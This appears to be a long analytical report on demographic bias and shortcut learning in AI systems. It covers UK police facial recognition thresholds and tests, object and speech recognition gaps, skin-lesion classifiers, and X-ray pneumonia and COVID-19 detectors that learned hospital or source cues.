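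The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a cohort of 401 people, whom the researchers found through agencies for actors and extras and among teenage police cadets. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women and 86 white men; the other 24 were of mixed or other ethnicity. They posed for custody-style photographs, selfies, and smartphone and camera pictures indoors and outdoors. The researchers put one custody-style picture of each person into a database with about 180,000 real custody pictures from London's Metropolitan Police. These filler pictures showed strangers with whom the software might confuse a member of the cohort, and there were about 30,000 for each sex within each of the three main ethnic groups.

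The researchers then ran two kinds of search. In the first, they submitted the cohort's 3,513 remaining pictures, each showing a person who was in the database. The true positive rate is the share of these searches that returned the right person. In the second, they submitted all 3,914 pictures but left the pictured person's entry out of the database for each search, so any match was false. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned anyone.

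When the software listed the most similar faces without applying a threshold, it put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, and the three errors were not all in one group. But without a threshold, the software returns a list even when the person is not in the database. A threshold on the similarity score lets it return nothing when no face is similar enough. The differences between groups appeared when the researchers applied one.

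| Group | True positive rate at 0.9 | True positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.9% | 99.0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
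| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but the rate was 0.04% for white men and women combined and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed 17% of the Black men in the database and only 1% of the Asian men. A threshold of 0.85 was a compromise, with an overall true positive rate of 97.4% and a false positive rate of 0.2% overall and 1.2% for Black women. At that threshold, the differences in false positives between groups were too small for the researchers to test for statistical significance.

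The table also suggests that the problem differs between groups. Black men had few false positives at 0.8 and many misses at 0.9, as would be expected if their similarity scores ran low for right and wrong matches alike. Asian men had the opposite pattern. Setting a different threshold for each group could in principle correct such shifts, although treating people differently by ethnicity would raise legal and ethical objections. It would help Black women less. They had far more false positives than white women and no better a true positive rate at 0.9, so their scores for right and wrong matches seem to overlap more.

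The software appears to produce more false matches for some groups than for others, but the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Newspapers and campaigners have often repeated that a false match is about 100 times more likely for some groups than for others. The 0.04% rate for white participants amounts to about one false positive in roughly 1,600 searches, so one more would have doubled the rate and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for white participants.

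The rates also do not carry over directly to police work. The national database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so each search has far more chances of finding a stranger who looks similar. If every comparison had the same independent chance of error, a false positive rate of 0.1% against 180,000 photographs would become about 10% against 19 million. Real comparisons are not independent, but NIST's identification tests also find that errors rise as the database grows, according to Biometric Update. The mix of people in the database matters too, because most false matches are with someone of the same sex and ethnicity. The test's filler contained equal numbers from each group, which made the comparison between groups fair. In a database with many more white men than Black women, white men would have more strangers to be confused with, which would change the ratio between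 the groups' false positive rates.

### How police chiefs chose the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published these results in December 2025, according to internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to the documents, this greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the order, whereas the police inspectorate dates both the announcement of the higher threshold and its reversal to November 2024.

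The forces were in effect judging the software by the number of leads, which neither rate in the laboratory's test measures. A lead counts whether it is right or wrong, so false positives raise the score. Suppose that officers make 1,000 searches, that 100 of the people they are looking for are in the database, and that the laboratory's rates apply. At a threshold of 0.7, the software finds all 100, give or take one, and returns only strangers in about 293 of the other 900 searches. At 0.9, it finds 92 and returns no strangers. The share of searches with a possible match drops from 39% to 9%, about as steep a fall as the police saw, even though the software misses only eight of the 100 people.

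The police may well have lost a larger share of correct matches than that. Stills from security cameras are often much worse than the pictures in the test, and a poor picture of the right person gets a lower score. The laboratory warned that the threshold might need to be adjusted for image quality. The inspectorate found that the higher threshold had reduced correct matches as well as false ones, but the figures of 56% and 14% do not show how much of the fall came from losing correct matches. The police could have measured this loss by taking a sample of solved cases in which they had identified the person by other means, and counting how many correct matches disappeared at the higher threshold. Police forces have a legitimate interest in that number, and it would have been a better argument for the lower threshold than the number of leads.

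The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that, at the threshold police use, the software returns the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the true positive rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, which suggests that police use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. If so, their threshold is in the range where the laboratory found large gaps in false positives.

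The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". Its main defence was that people check the results. A trained user compares the faces, an investigating officer then reviews the match, and neither may treat it as evidence. The laboratory did not test this safeguard because it studied only the algorithm's output. Human checks will remove some false matches, but checking is hard because the software has picked the most similar faces from among millions.

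In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, after an inspection requested by the government. The report's press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, says that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately. Forces must audit 1% of their searches. Two forces in England and Wales had audited the required number and ten had audited more, but seven had not appointed an auditor and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t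 know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) reports that in a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identifying someone. The Home Office relies on these checks, but forces apply them unevenly.

No one knows whether the bias has led to wrongful arrests. By November 2025 forces had reported none resulting from searches of the database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but forces that audit few of their searches are unlikely to find all their mistakes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from a parliamentary committee to the home secretary, cites allegations that police wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after misidentifications, including a newspaper report of an Asian man arrested over a burglary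 100 miles away. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Even a well-documented wrongful arrest would not show that bias had caused it, because software with equal error rates for every group would also produce some false matches.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, MBSS, from the French company Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested it too. In its separate *Summary* (2025) of that test, the Home Office says that at some settings the new algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups. This is a weaker claim than an absence of bias, because a real gap can fall short of statistical significance when each group contains only a few dozen people. The claim also holds only at some settings, so it helps only if the police use those settings. The parliamentary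 committee asked the home secretary in March 2026 whether the rules would require the police to do so.

The old algorithm also had a setting that produced no false positives in the laboratory's test, but police loosened the setting they were using because it produced too few leads. They will face the same pressure with the new algorithm. The Home Office had planned operational trials for early 2026, but in November the inspectorate's report still described the improvement as a future one and recommended that the Home Office set up the new national system by December 2027. The campaign group Big Brother Watch takes the report to mean that police are still using the old algorithm.

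The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had regular contact with the Home Office and the police about their use of data. But in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing.

### Two studies of one force's cameras

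Essex Police, a force east of London, uses live facial recognition. Cameras in a public place compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and officers may stop someone when the system raises an alert. The force bought its software from the Israeli company Corsight.

The force's first assessment of the risk of bias relied on a test of another company's software. The force said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to keep false positives even between groups, but that threshold came from the National Physical Laboratory's study of an algorithm made by the Japanese company NEC, which other forces use. Similarity scores have no common scale, as the National Physical Laboratory notes in its report on the national database, so a threshold that works for one company's algorithm may not work for another's. The force had also reported a single false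 alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. This was good evidence that false alerts were rare, but it did not show how many wanted people the system missed, or whether it missed people from some groups more often.

Essex Police then commissioned two studies of its own system, both published in March 2026 and described in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Researchers from the University of Cambridge ran a field experiment in which paid actors played people on the watchlist. At the force's operating threshold of 55, on Corsight's own scale, the system identified 50.7% of them and made very few false identifications. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's Apollo 4 software with the dataset from its NEC study and found a true positive rate of 89% at the same threshold. The false positive rate was about 1 in 57,000 with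 1,800 people on the watchlist and ten times higher, about 1 in 5,700, with 18,000.

The studies seem to disagree about bias, but their results lean the same way. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was more likely to identify men than women, and "statistically significantly more likely to correctly identify black participants", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026). The laboratory found no significant differences by sex or ethnicity, though its true positive rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. "Not significant" means that chance could plausibly produce such a gap in a cohort of that size, not that the groups are equal. An eight-point gap would matter if it held up in a larger test.

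The gap between 50.7% and 89% is harder to explain by chance. The studies used different people and footage, and they may have tested different versions of the software, because the force was working with the supplier to update it between the first deployments and the later assessment. Detection rates can also differ more between groups when a system finds half its targets than when it finds nearly all of them. The Cambridge experiment is the better guide to what people in Essex experienced, because it was closer to the way the force used the system in 2025. The laboratory's test is more useful for comparing Corsight's algorithm with others.

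The bias in Essex also has a different effect from the bias in the national database. False alerts were rare, so few innocent people were at risk, but a wanted person who was Black was more likely to be caught than one who was white. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, said this warranted further investigation. Even if every identification is correct, a system that finds wanted people at different rates enforces the law more strictly against some groups than others, and few police forces would say they intended that.

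Essex Police last used the cameras on 26 August 2025. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) disclosed that the force had paused deployments over possible problems with accuracy and bias. By March 2026 the force said it had revised its procedures and was confident it could start again.

### Training data and other explanations

When software makes more errors on one group's faces, many people infer that its training data contained too few faces from that group. The best evidence for this in tests of finished products comes from NIST's 2019 report. Most algorithms had many more false positives for East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but a number of algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Chinese developers presumably train on more East Asian faces, so this result is what one would expect if training data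 cause the gap. It also counts against the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder for software to tell apart.

This evidence falls short of proof because NIST did not see anyone's training data. Companies keep these collections secret for commercial and sometimes legal reasons, and NIST receives only the finished program. NIST stated in its report that it had not analyzed cause and effect. Chinese developers probably also test their software mainly on East Asian faces and pick the version that does best on them. If so, the choice of test faces, which is part of the performance measure, could produce some of the same advantage even if the training data were no different. Only a researcher who can retrain a system and change one thing at a time can separate the two effects. Experiments that retrain systems on balanced collections of faces have had mixed success in closing the gaps.

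The 2026 results could also have more than one cause. Almost every algorithm has its largest disparity for West Africans, wherever its developer is based. A worldwide shortage of photographs of West Africans would explain this, since few companies have large collections of them. Women are at a disadvantage just as consistently. A shortage is a less obvious explanation for that, because women are half the population, although collections of photographs from the internet often contain more men.

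Hairstyles account for part of the difference in accuracy between the sexes, because women's hair more often covers part of the face and leaves the software less to compare. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology* (2021), Vítor Albiero and colleagues chose test pictures in which the same amount of face was visible for both sexes. Without any new training data, this removed the gap in missed matches, and balancing the pictures for makeup improved women's results further. The gap in false positives remained. The researchers suggest that pictures of two different women may be more alike than pictures of two different men, but this is hard to separate from what an algorithm has learned to notice.

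Image quality strongly affects accuracy. In NIST's 2026 tests, one algorithm from the company TrueSight failed to match 0.14% of pairs when it compared visa photographs with pictures from a border crossing, and 3.73% when one of the pictures came from a self-service kiosk, where lighting and pose vary more. If cameras expose dark skin badly, the software could make more errors on people with dark skin. But poor images mainly make the software miss true matches, so they are a weaker explanation for the false positives in NIST's 2019 report, which differed widely between regions even on good-quality application photographs.

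The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's and Corsight's algorithms with the dataset from its NEC study, and the results are another reason to doubt explanations based only on faces or cameras. Black men had the lowest true positive rate with Cognitec's algorithm at a threshold of 0.9, but the highest with Corsight's. The comparison is imperfect, because a live system works from video and the Corsight differences were not statistically significant. If the reversal is real, however, the algorithms or their settings must account for it, since a feature of the people themselves would have affected both algorithms. The threshold alone can make a large difference. With the same training data and photographs, Cognitec's true positive rate for Black men was within half a point of the average at a threshold of 0.8, but nine points below it at 0.9.

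For the people in a police database, the choice of whom to search for can matter even more. A false match in a retrospective search harms the person in the database who resembles the unknown person in the picture, because the lookalike may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would come first on the list when a search returned only people other than the one in the picture, using a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of these false suspects and white men 4%. When the researchers reweighted the searches to match the mix of people police arrest, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. They concluded that the mix of people in the searches can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

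That conclusion is right about the totals, but comparing them with the arrests still shows the bias. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women made up about 1% of the people in the six groups but 9% of the false suspects, and Asian men made up about 7% of the people but 27% of the false suspects. White men made up 69% of those arrested and 29% of the false suspects. Better training data might bring these proportions closer together, but would not change whom the police decide to search for.

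## Object, speech and medical-image recognition tested on new populations

When a system does badly on new people, its training data may have contained too few examples like them, or plenty of examples that carried a misleading cue, such as the grass in most photos of cows. Error rates for each group do not show which problem caused the errors. Researchers can find out by changing one feature of the input and seeing whether the answer changes, or by retraining the system on different data.

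### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from around the world, with a record of each family's income. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues used it to test five commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and one network trained only on public data. The photographs showed 117 kinds of object and came from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system gave five labels per photograph, and human annotators counted the answer as right if any of them matched the object's name.

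Object-recognition accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500 a month, and all six systems showed the same pattern. Accuracy averaged about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six systems mistook soap in a Nepali home for food, with guesses that included cheese, bread and "comfort food".

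DeVries and colleagues suspected a shortage of training examples. They mapped the photographs in three popular public collections and found few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. People had also built most such collections by searching the web for English words, and searching for the same object in Hindi can return pictures that look quite different. But the companies had not published their training data, and the systems might have made some of the same errors by relying on a misleading cue. The researchers noticed that poorer families often keep toothbrushes outside a bathroom. A system that recognises a toothbrush partly by the sink behind it will miss those, however many toothbrushes its training data includes.

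The test could not separate the two explanations, because the objects and their surroundings both differed between the two kinds of home. Photographing the same bar of soap in both would have separated them. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) made some progress by having annotators record how roughly 14,000 Dollar Street pictures differed from typical pictures of the same kind of object, for example in pose, size, style or whether something blocked the view.

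Some of the gap comes from the test's labels. DeVries and colleagues mentioned that "refrigerator" in a poor home could mean a pot for keeping things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabelled a larger version of Dollar Street and found that, on average, 38% of the pictures in a category did not show the object in the label. A language model made that comparison, so the figure is approximate. A system that correctly identifies a clay pot is marked wrong if the label says "refrigerator", and such labels put poorer homes at a disadvantage.

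Nwatu and colleagues also tested two newer models, CLIP (2021) and SigLIP 2 (2025), which score how well a picture fits a piece of text. If a category contained n pictures, they took the n top-scoring pictures and counted how many were right. CLIP still did better on richer homes. They then replaced each object's name with its function, so that "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. In the typical category, this reduced the gap between richer and poorer homes by 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2. Nobody retrained either model, so CLIP must already have learned to connect a straw mat with sleeping, and part of the gap came from using names such as "bed".

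With this change, however, CLIP found fewer correct pictures overall. When asked for an object that cleans dishes, for instance, it returned pictures of dishes and cutlery. Text that combined an object's name with its function almost removed the link between income and CLIP's scores, improving results for poorer homes and slightly worsening them for richer ones.

A gap therefore remained in a model released in 2025, but these figures can't show whether it has narrowed since 2019, because DeVries and colleagues had people judge a system's five best guesses and Nwatu and colleagues measured how well a model could find pictures. Neither study covers the large chat models that many people now use to identify things in photographs. Developers may also have little reason to notice the gap, because 34 of the 100 rarest objects in the relabelled collection appeared in none of the category lists of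 seven widely used datasets. A team that tests only on those datasets never measures how its system handles those 34 objects.

### Speech in different dialects and accents

Researchers usually score a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with a careful human one and count the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the human transcript, the rate is

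$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, measured the word error rate of speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, cut into clips of 5 to 50 seconds. Matching the clips by length and by the speaker's age and sex left 2,141 for each race. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser did best, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's did worst, at 0.45 and 0.23. At least half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

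The Black speakers varied in how much they used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers counted the dialect's features per word in 150 clips, 50 from each of the three places where Black speakers were interviewed.

| Place of interview | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 0.38 | 0.19 |
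| Washington, DC | Black | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | White | 0.18 | not counted |
| Humboldt County, California | White | 0.15 | not counted |

Error rates rose the more heavily speakers used the dialect. In Rochester, where speakers used it least, the recognisers were almost as accurate as they were for white Californians. This suggests that the recognisers transcribed the dialect poorly, and some Black speakers hardly use it.

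Koenecke and colleagues then asked which part of the recognisers caused the gap. An acoustic model identifies the speech sounds in a recording, and a language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Vocabulary could not explain the gap, since the vocabulary of Google's recogniser included at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of the words the white speakers used. The researchers could not inspect the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones for perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model rates as plausible continuations, so lower is better. One of the models, GPT-2, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when the researchers compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, and they concluded that the acoustic models were responsible.

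The identical phrases are the best part of this evidence because they rule out differences in wording, but the recordings could still differ in quality. The Black and white speakers came from separate collections of interviews, made in different states. If one team used poorer microphones or noisier rooms, an acoustic model would make more mistakes on that team's recordings of the same phrases, whatever the speaker's dialect. The low error rate in Rochester is evidence against a recording fault throughout the collection of Black speakers, although recording quality could also differ between its three locations.

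The language models may also be part of the problem. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor", a normal sentence in the dialect, and 67 for "he's a pastor". The Black speakers also used fewer different words overall, which makes speech easier to predict and could have hidden this difference in the average perplexity. Martin and Tang (2020) replied to Koenecke and colleagues that developers have to look beyond the acoustic model. They studied the dialect's habitual "be", as in "she be working", meaning she usually works. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a review of the field, reports that Google's recogniser and DeepSpeech both recognised this "be" less well than the ordinary one.

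Newer recognisers have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used for their own tests. Many of the speakers had learned English as a second language and others had regional accents, so this was not a repeat of the 2020 study. The gap for each set was the error rate for the accent with the most errors minus the rate for standard American or southern British English. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

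The gap shrank significantly with release date in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still had a gap of 10 points. The error rate for a minority accent also sometimes rose from one generation of systems to the next, by as much as 65 points.

With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant, so the researchers could have missed slow progress in the other six sets. They also ordered the systems by date, although some developers mainly wanted to cover more languages or tasks. A person who could pick the best recogniser for their own accent may therefore have had better choices each year, but a company that installs the newest one cannot count on an improvement for every customer.

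Metzger and colleagues blame the developers' tests. The technical reports for these systems describe 61 evaluations, of which only 12 considered different accents at all. Developers would notice if a new version did worse on standard American English, but could easily release one that did worse on Vietnamese English without noticing. Meta tested one of its systems on all of Common Voice, a collection of speech in many languages, where minority accents of English make up too small a share to affect the average.

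The two speech studies, like the face recognition tests, cannot separate the effects of the developers' training data from those of their test data. Koenecke and colleagues sensibly recommended more varied training data, but they had no access to the data the companies had used.

### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Skin-disease classifiers can be tested against more reliable diagnoses, because doctors can biopsy a suspicious lesion. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs of people with varied skin tones whose diagnoses had been confirmed by biopsy, and found that the classifiers did worse on dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a later meta-analysis, estimates that the AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin.

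A general-purpose chatbot has shown the same weakness. In the 2025 study *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Patel Housley and colleagues showed ChatGPT-4o 324 biopsy-confirmed images. The chatbot missed a larger share of melanomas on skin types III to VI of the Fitzpatrick scale, which *Gender Shades* also used, than on lighter skin. It also raised more false alarms on the darker skin types, so a different threshold could not have fixed both problems.

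Most current classifiers depend on a few large public archives with few images of dark skin, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) tested whether this shortage explains worse performance on darker skin by training one set of models on lighter skin and another on darker skin, with equal numbers of images. The models had to distinguish melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less dangerous cancer. The models for lighter skin still did better on all four measures, including the true positive rate.

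Unequal numbers cannot explain that result, but each group had only 150 images, so a few unusually difficult ones could have caused it. The images may also have differed in more than skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* lists the mix of lesions, the part of the body and how the image was taken as other explanations that most studies cannot exclude. Melanoma on dark skin often appears on the palms or soles, so comparing skin tones can also mean comparing body parts. The kind of camera may matter too, because *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found that systems did best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone pictures.

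The skin-tone groups used in these comparisons are themselves uncertain. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and that studies have questioned how consistently people apply it. There is good evidence that many systems do worse on dark skin, but it does not show how much training on more photographs of dark skin would reduce the gap.

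### How a hospital becomes a sign of pneumonia

Chest X-rays provide much clearer evidence of a misleading cue. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from patients too ill to travel to the X-ray department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai scans also counted a scan as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so a positive label meant something different there.

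When the researchers pooled the Mount Sinai and NIH scans, the hospital strongly predicted the label, so a network could reduce its loss by identifying where a scan came from. A network they trained to identify the hospital misclassified only 12 of 22,062 NIH scans and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans.

The metal token that Geirhos and colleagues mention was one clue to which hospital a scan came from, but removing it would not have hidden the source. The researchers divided each scan into 49 regions and found that, on a typical NIH scan, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Small differences in equipment or image processing probably affect the whole image.

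A network can then combine the hospital's pneumonia rate with any signs of disease it detects in the lungs. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, had a measured AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. If someone picks one scan of each kind at random, the rule therefore ranks the one with pneumonia higher about 73% of the time. In another 25% of cases, both scans come from the same hospital and the ranking is left to chance. This gives an expected AUC of about 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.86, which is close to the measured value.

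Their actual network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from the two hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Networks trained on just one hospital's scans had about the same AUC on that hospital's held-out scans, 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH. Pooling the training data hardly improved the network's ability to tell which patients within a hospital had pneumonia, and most of the rise to 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

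In Indiana, the pooled network's AUC was 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks each trained at a single hospital. Pooling may have helped with new patients, although these figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. But the pooled network performed much worse in Indiana than on the held-out test.

Zech and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

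| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on held-out scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the label was tied to the hospital, the better the network did on the held-out test. With equal rates, its scores on the held-out and Indiana tests were almost the same. A shortage of examples cannot explain the pattern, because all five training sets had the same number of patients and cases. The fall in the Indiana column is less certain than the rise in the held-out column, again because of the 39 cases, but training on any of the four unequal sets gave a worse Indiana score than training on the equal one.

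The problem can also occur within one hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their portable scans without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of scanner was a clue to the disease. The researchers also warned about cues found in every hospital, such as the tube doctors insert into the chest to treat a collapsed lung. A network may learn to detect the tube, in which case it would perform well on treated patients in any hospital but miss those who still need treatment.

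### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so a model could label every scan correctly by recognizing its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach with 408 positive scans, mostly cropped from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 NIH scans as negatives. In other studies, the two collections differed even more. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published papers took their scans without COVID-19 from a set of children aged one to five. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* reports that some of the resulting models predicted whether a patient was a child.

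The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained did well on held-out scans but lost half their predictive performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks also did worse on the Spanish scans, so network size was not the cause. The Spanish positives were identified by laboratory tests and might have shown no visible disease, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on sources the models had seen and poor accuracy on others.

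The researchers mapped the parts of each scan that most affected the networks' answers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Such maps only suggest a cause, so the researchers also edited the scans. In one test, they swapped the side markers between the scans of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the first patient and rose about a million-fold for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive scans, also raised the odds.

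The marker swap left the lungs unchanged, so it shows directly that the network relied on a misleading cue. The data also had too few positive scans, only 408, but adding more from the same websites would have kept the link between source and label. Joseph Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that the usual corrections for such links do not work when the link is perfect. In that case, the negative source has no scans showing the disease for the network to learn from.

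External validation could reveal only some of these cues. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, in scans from new hospitals. If patients of one sex, or scans of one kind, are more often positive at both the original and the new hospitals, a network can use that correlation and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

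They recommended that every institution in a study collect both positive and negative scans, as Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports. Careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other cues. The faulty detectors probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors had laboratory tests, although several hospitals had installed one of the models for purposes that remain unclear.

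Newer networks still encode where a scan came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) examined large networks that developers train on many medical images and then adapt to particular tasks. A simple classifier, given the numbers these networks compute for each chest X-ray, identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of scans, and the institution, out of 37, for 46.6%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 31.9% and 20.3%, respectively. Any diagnostic system built on these networks could therefore use this cue, but it will gain from doing so only if its training data link the scanner or hospital to the disease.

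*RoentMod* (2025) used software that adds a disease to an existing X-ray to check whether a diagnostic network then reports other diseases too. Training the network on the edited X-rays removed most of these errors, though it still reported pneumonia too often when the software had added only a lung mass. Because each edited X-ray contained just one added disease, the network also learned to under-report a disease when another was present.

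## Experiments that change the training data

Zech and colleagues identified the cause of their network's errors by retraining it on scans they had chosen. Other researchers have also chosen their training data, varying the birds, the textures, the patients' sex or the compression of image files. In some experiments they changed only the random numbers that training starts from.

### Average error and small groups

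Suppose the data fall into groups, and let $p_g$ be the share of examples in group g. The average error of a system f is then

$$\text{err}(f) = \sum_g p_g\,\text{err}_g(f)$$

where $\text{err}_g(f)$ is its error rate within group g. Take a large group A and a small group B. A change that lowers the error rate in A by a points and raises it in B by b points improves the average whenever $p_A a > p_B b$. If A supplies 95% of the examples and B 5%, a gain of one point in A outweighs any loss of less than 19 points in B. Average loss splits up in the same way, so training faces the same trade.

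If a system can get both groups right, the formula doesn't explain why it would sacrifice accuracy on one of them. A rule that is right about everyone has the lowest possible average error, so a system that found one would not have to trade one group's accuracy for the other's. Yet neural networks often get small groups wrong even when such a rule exists.

### Waterbirds

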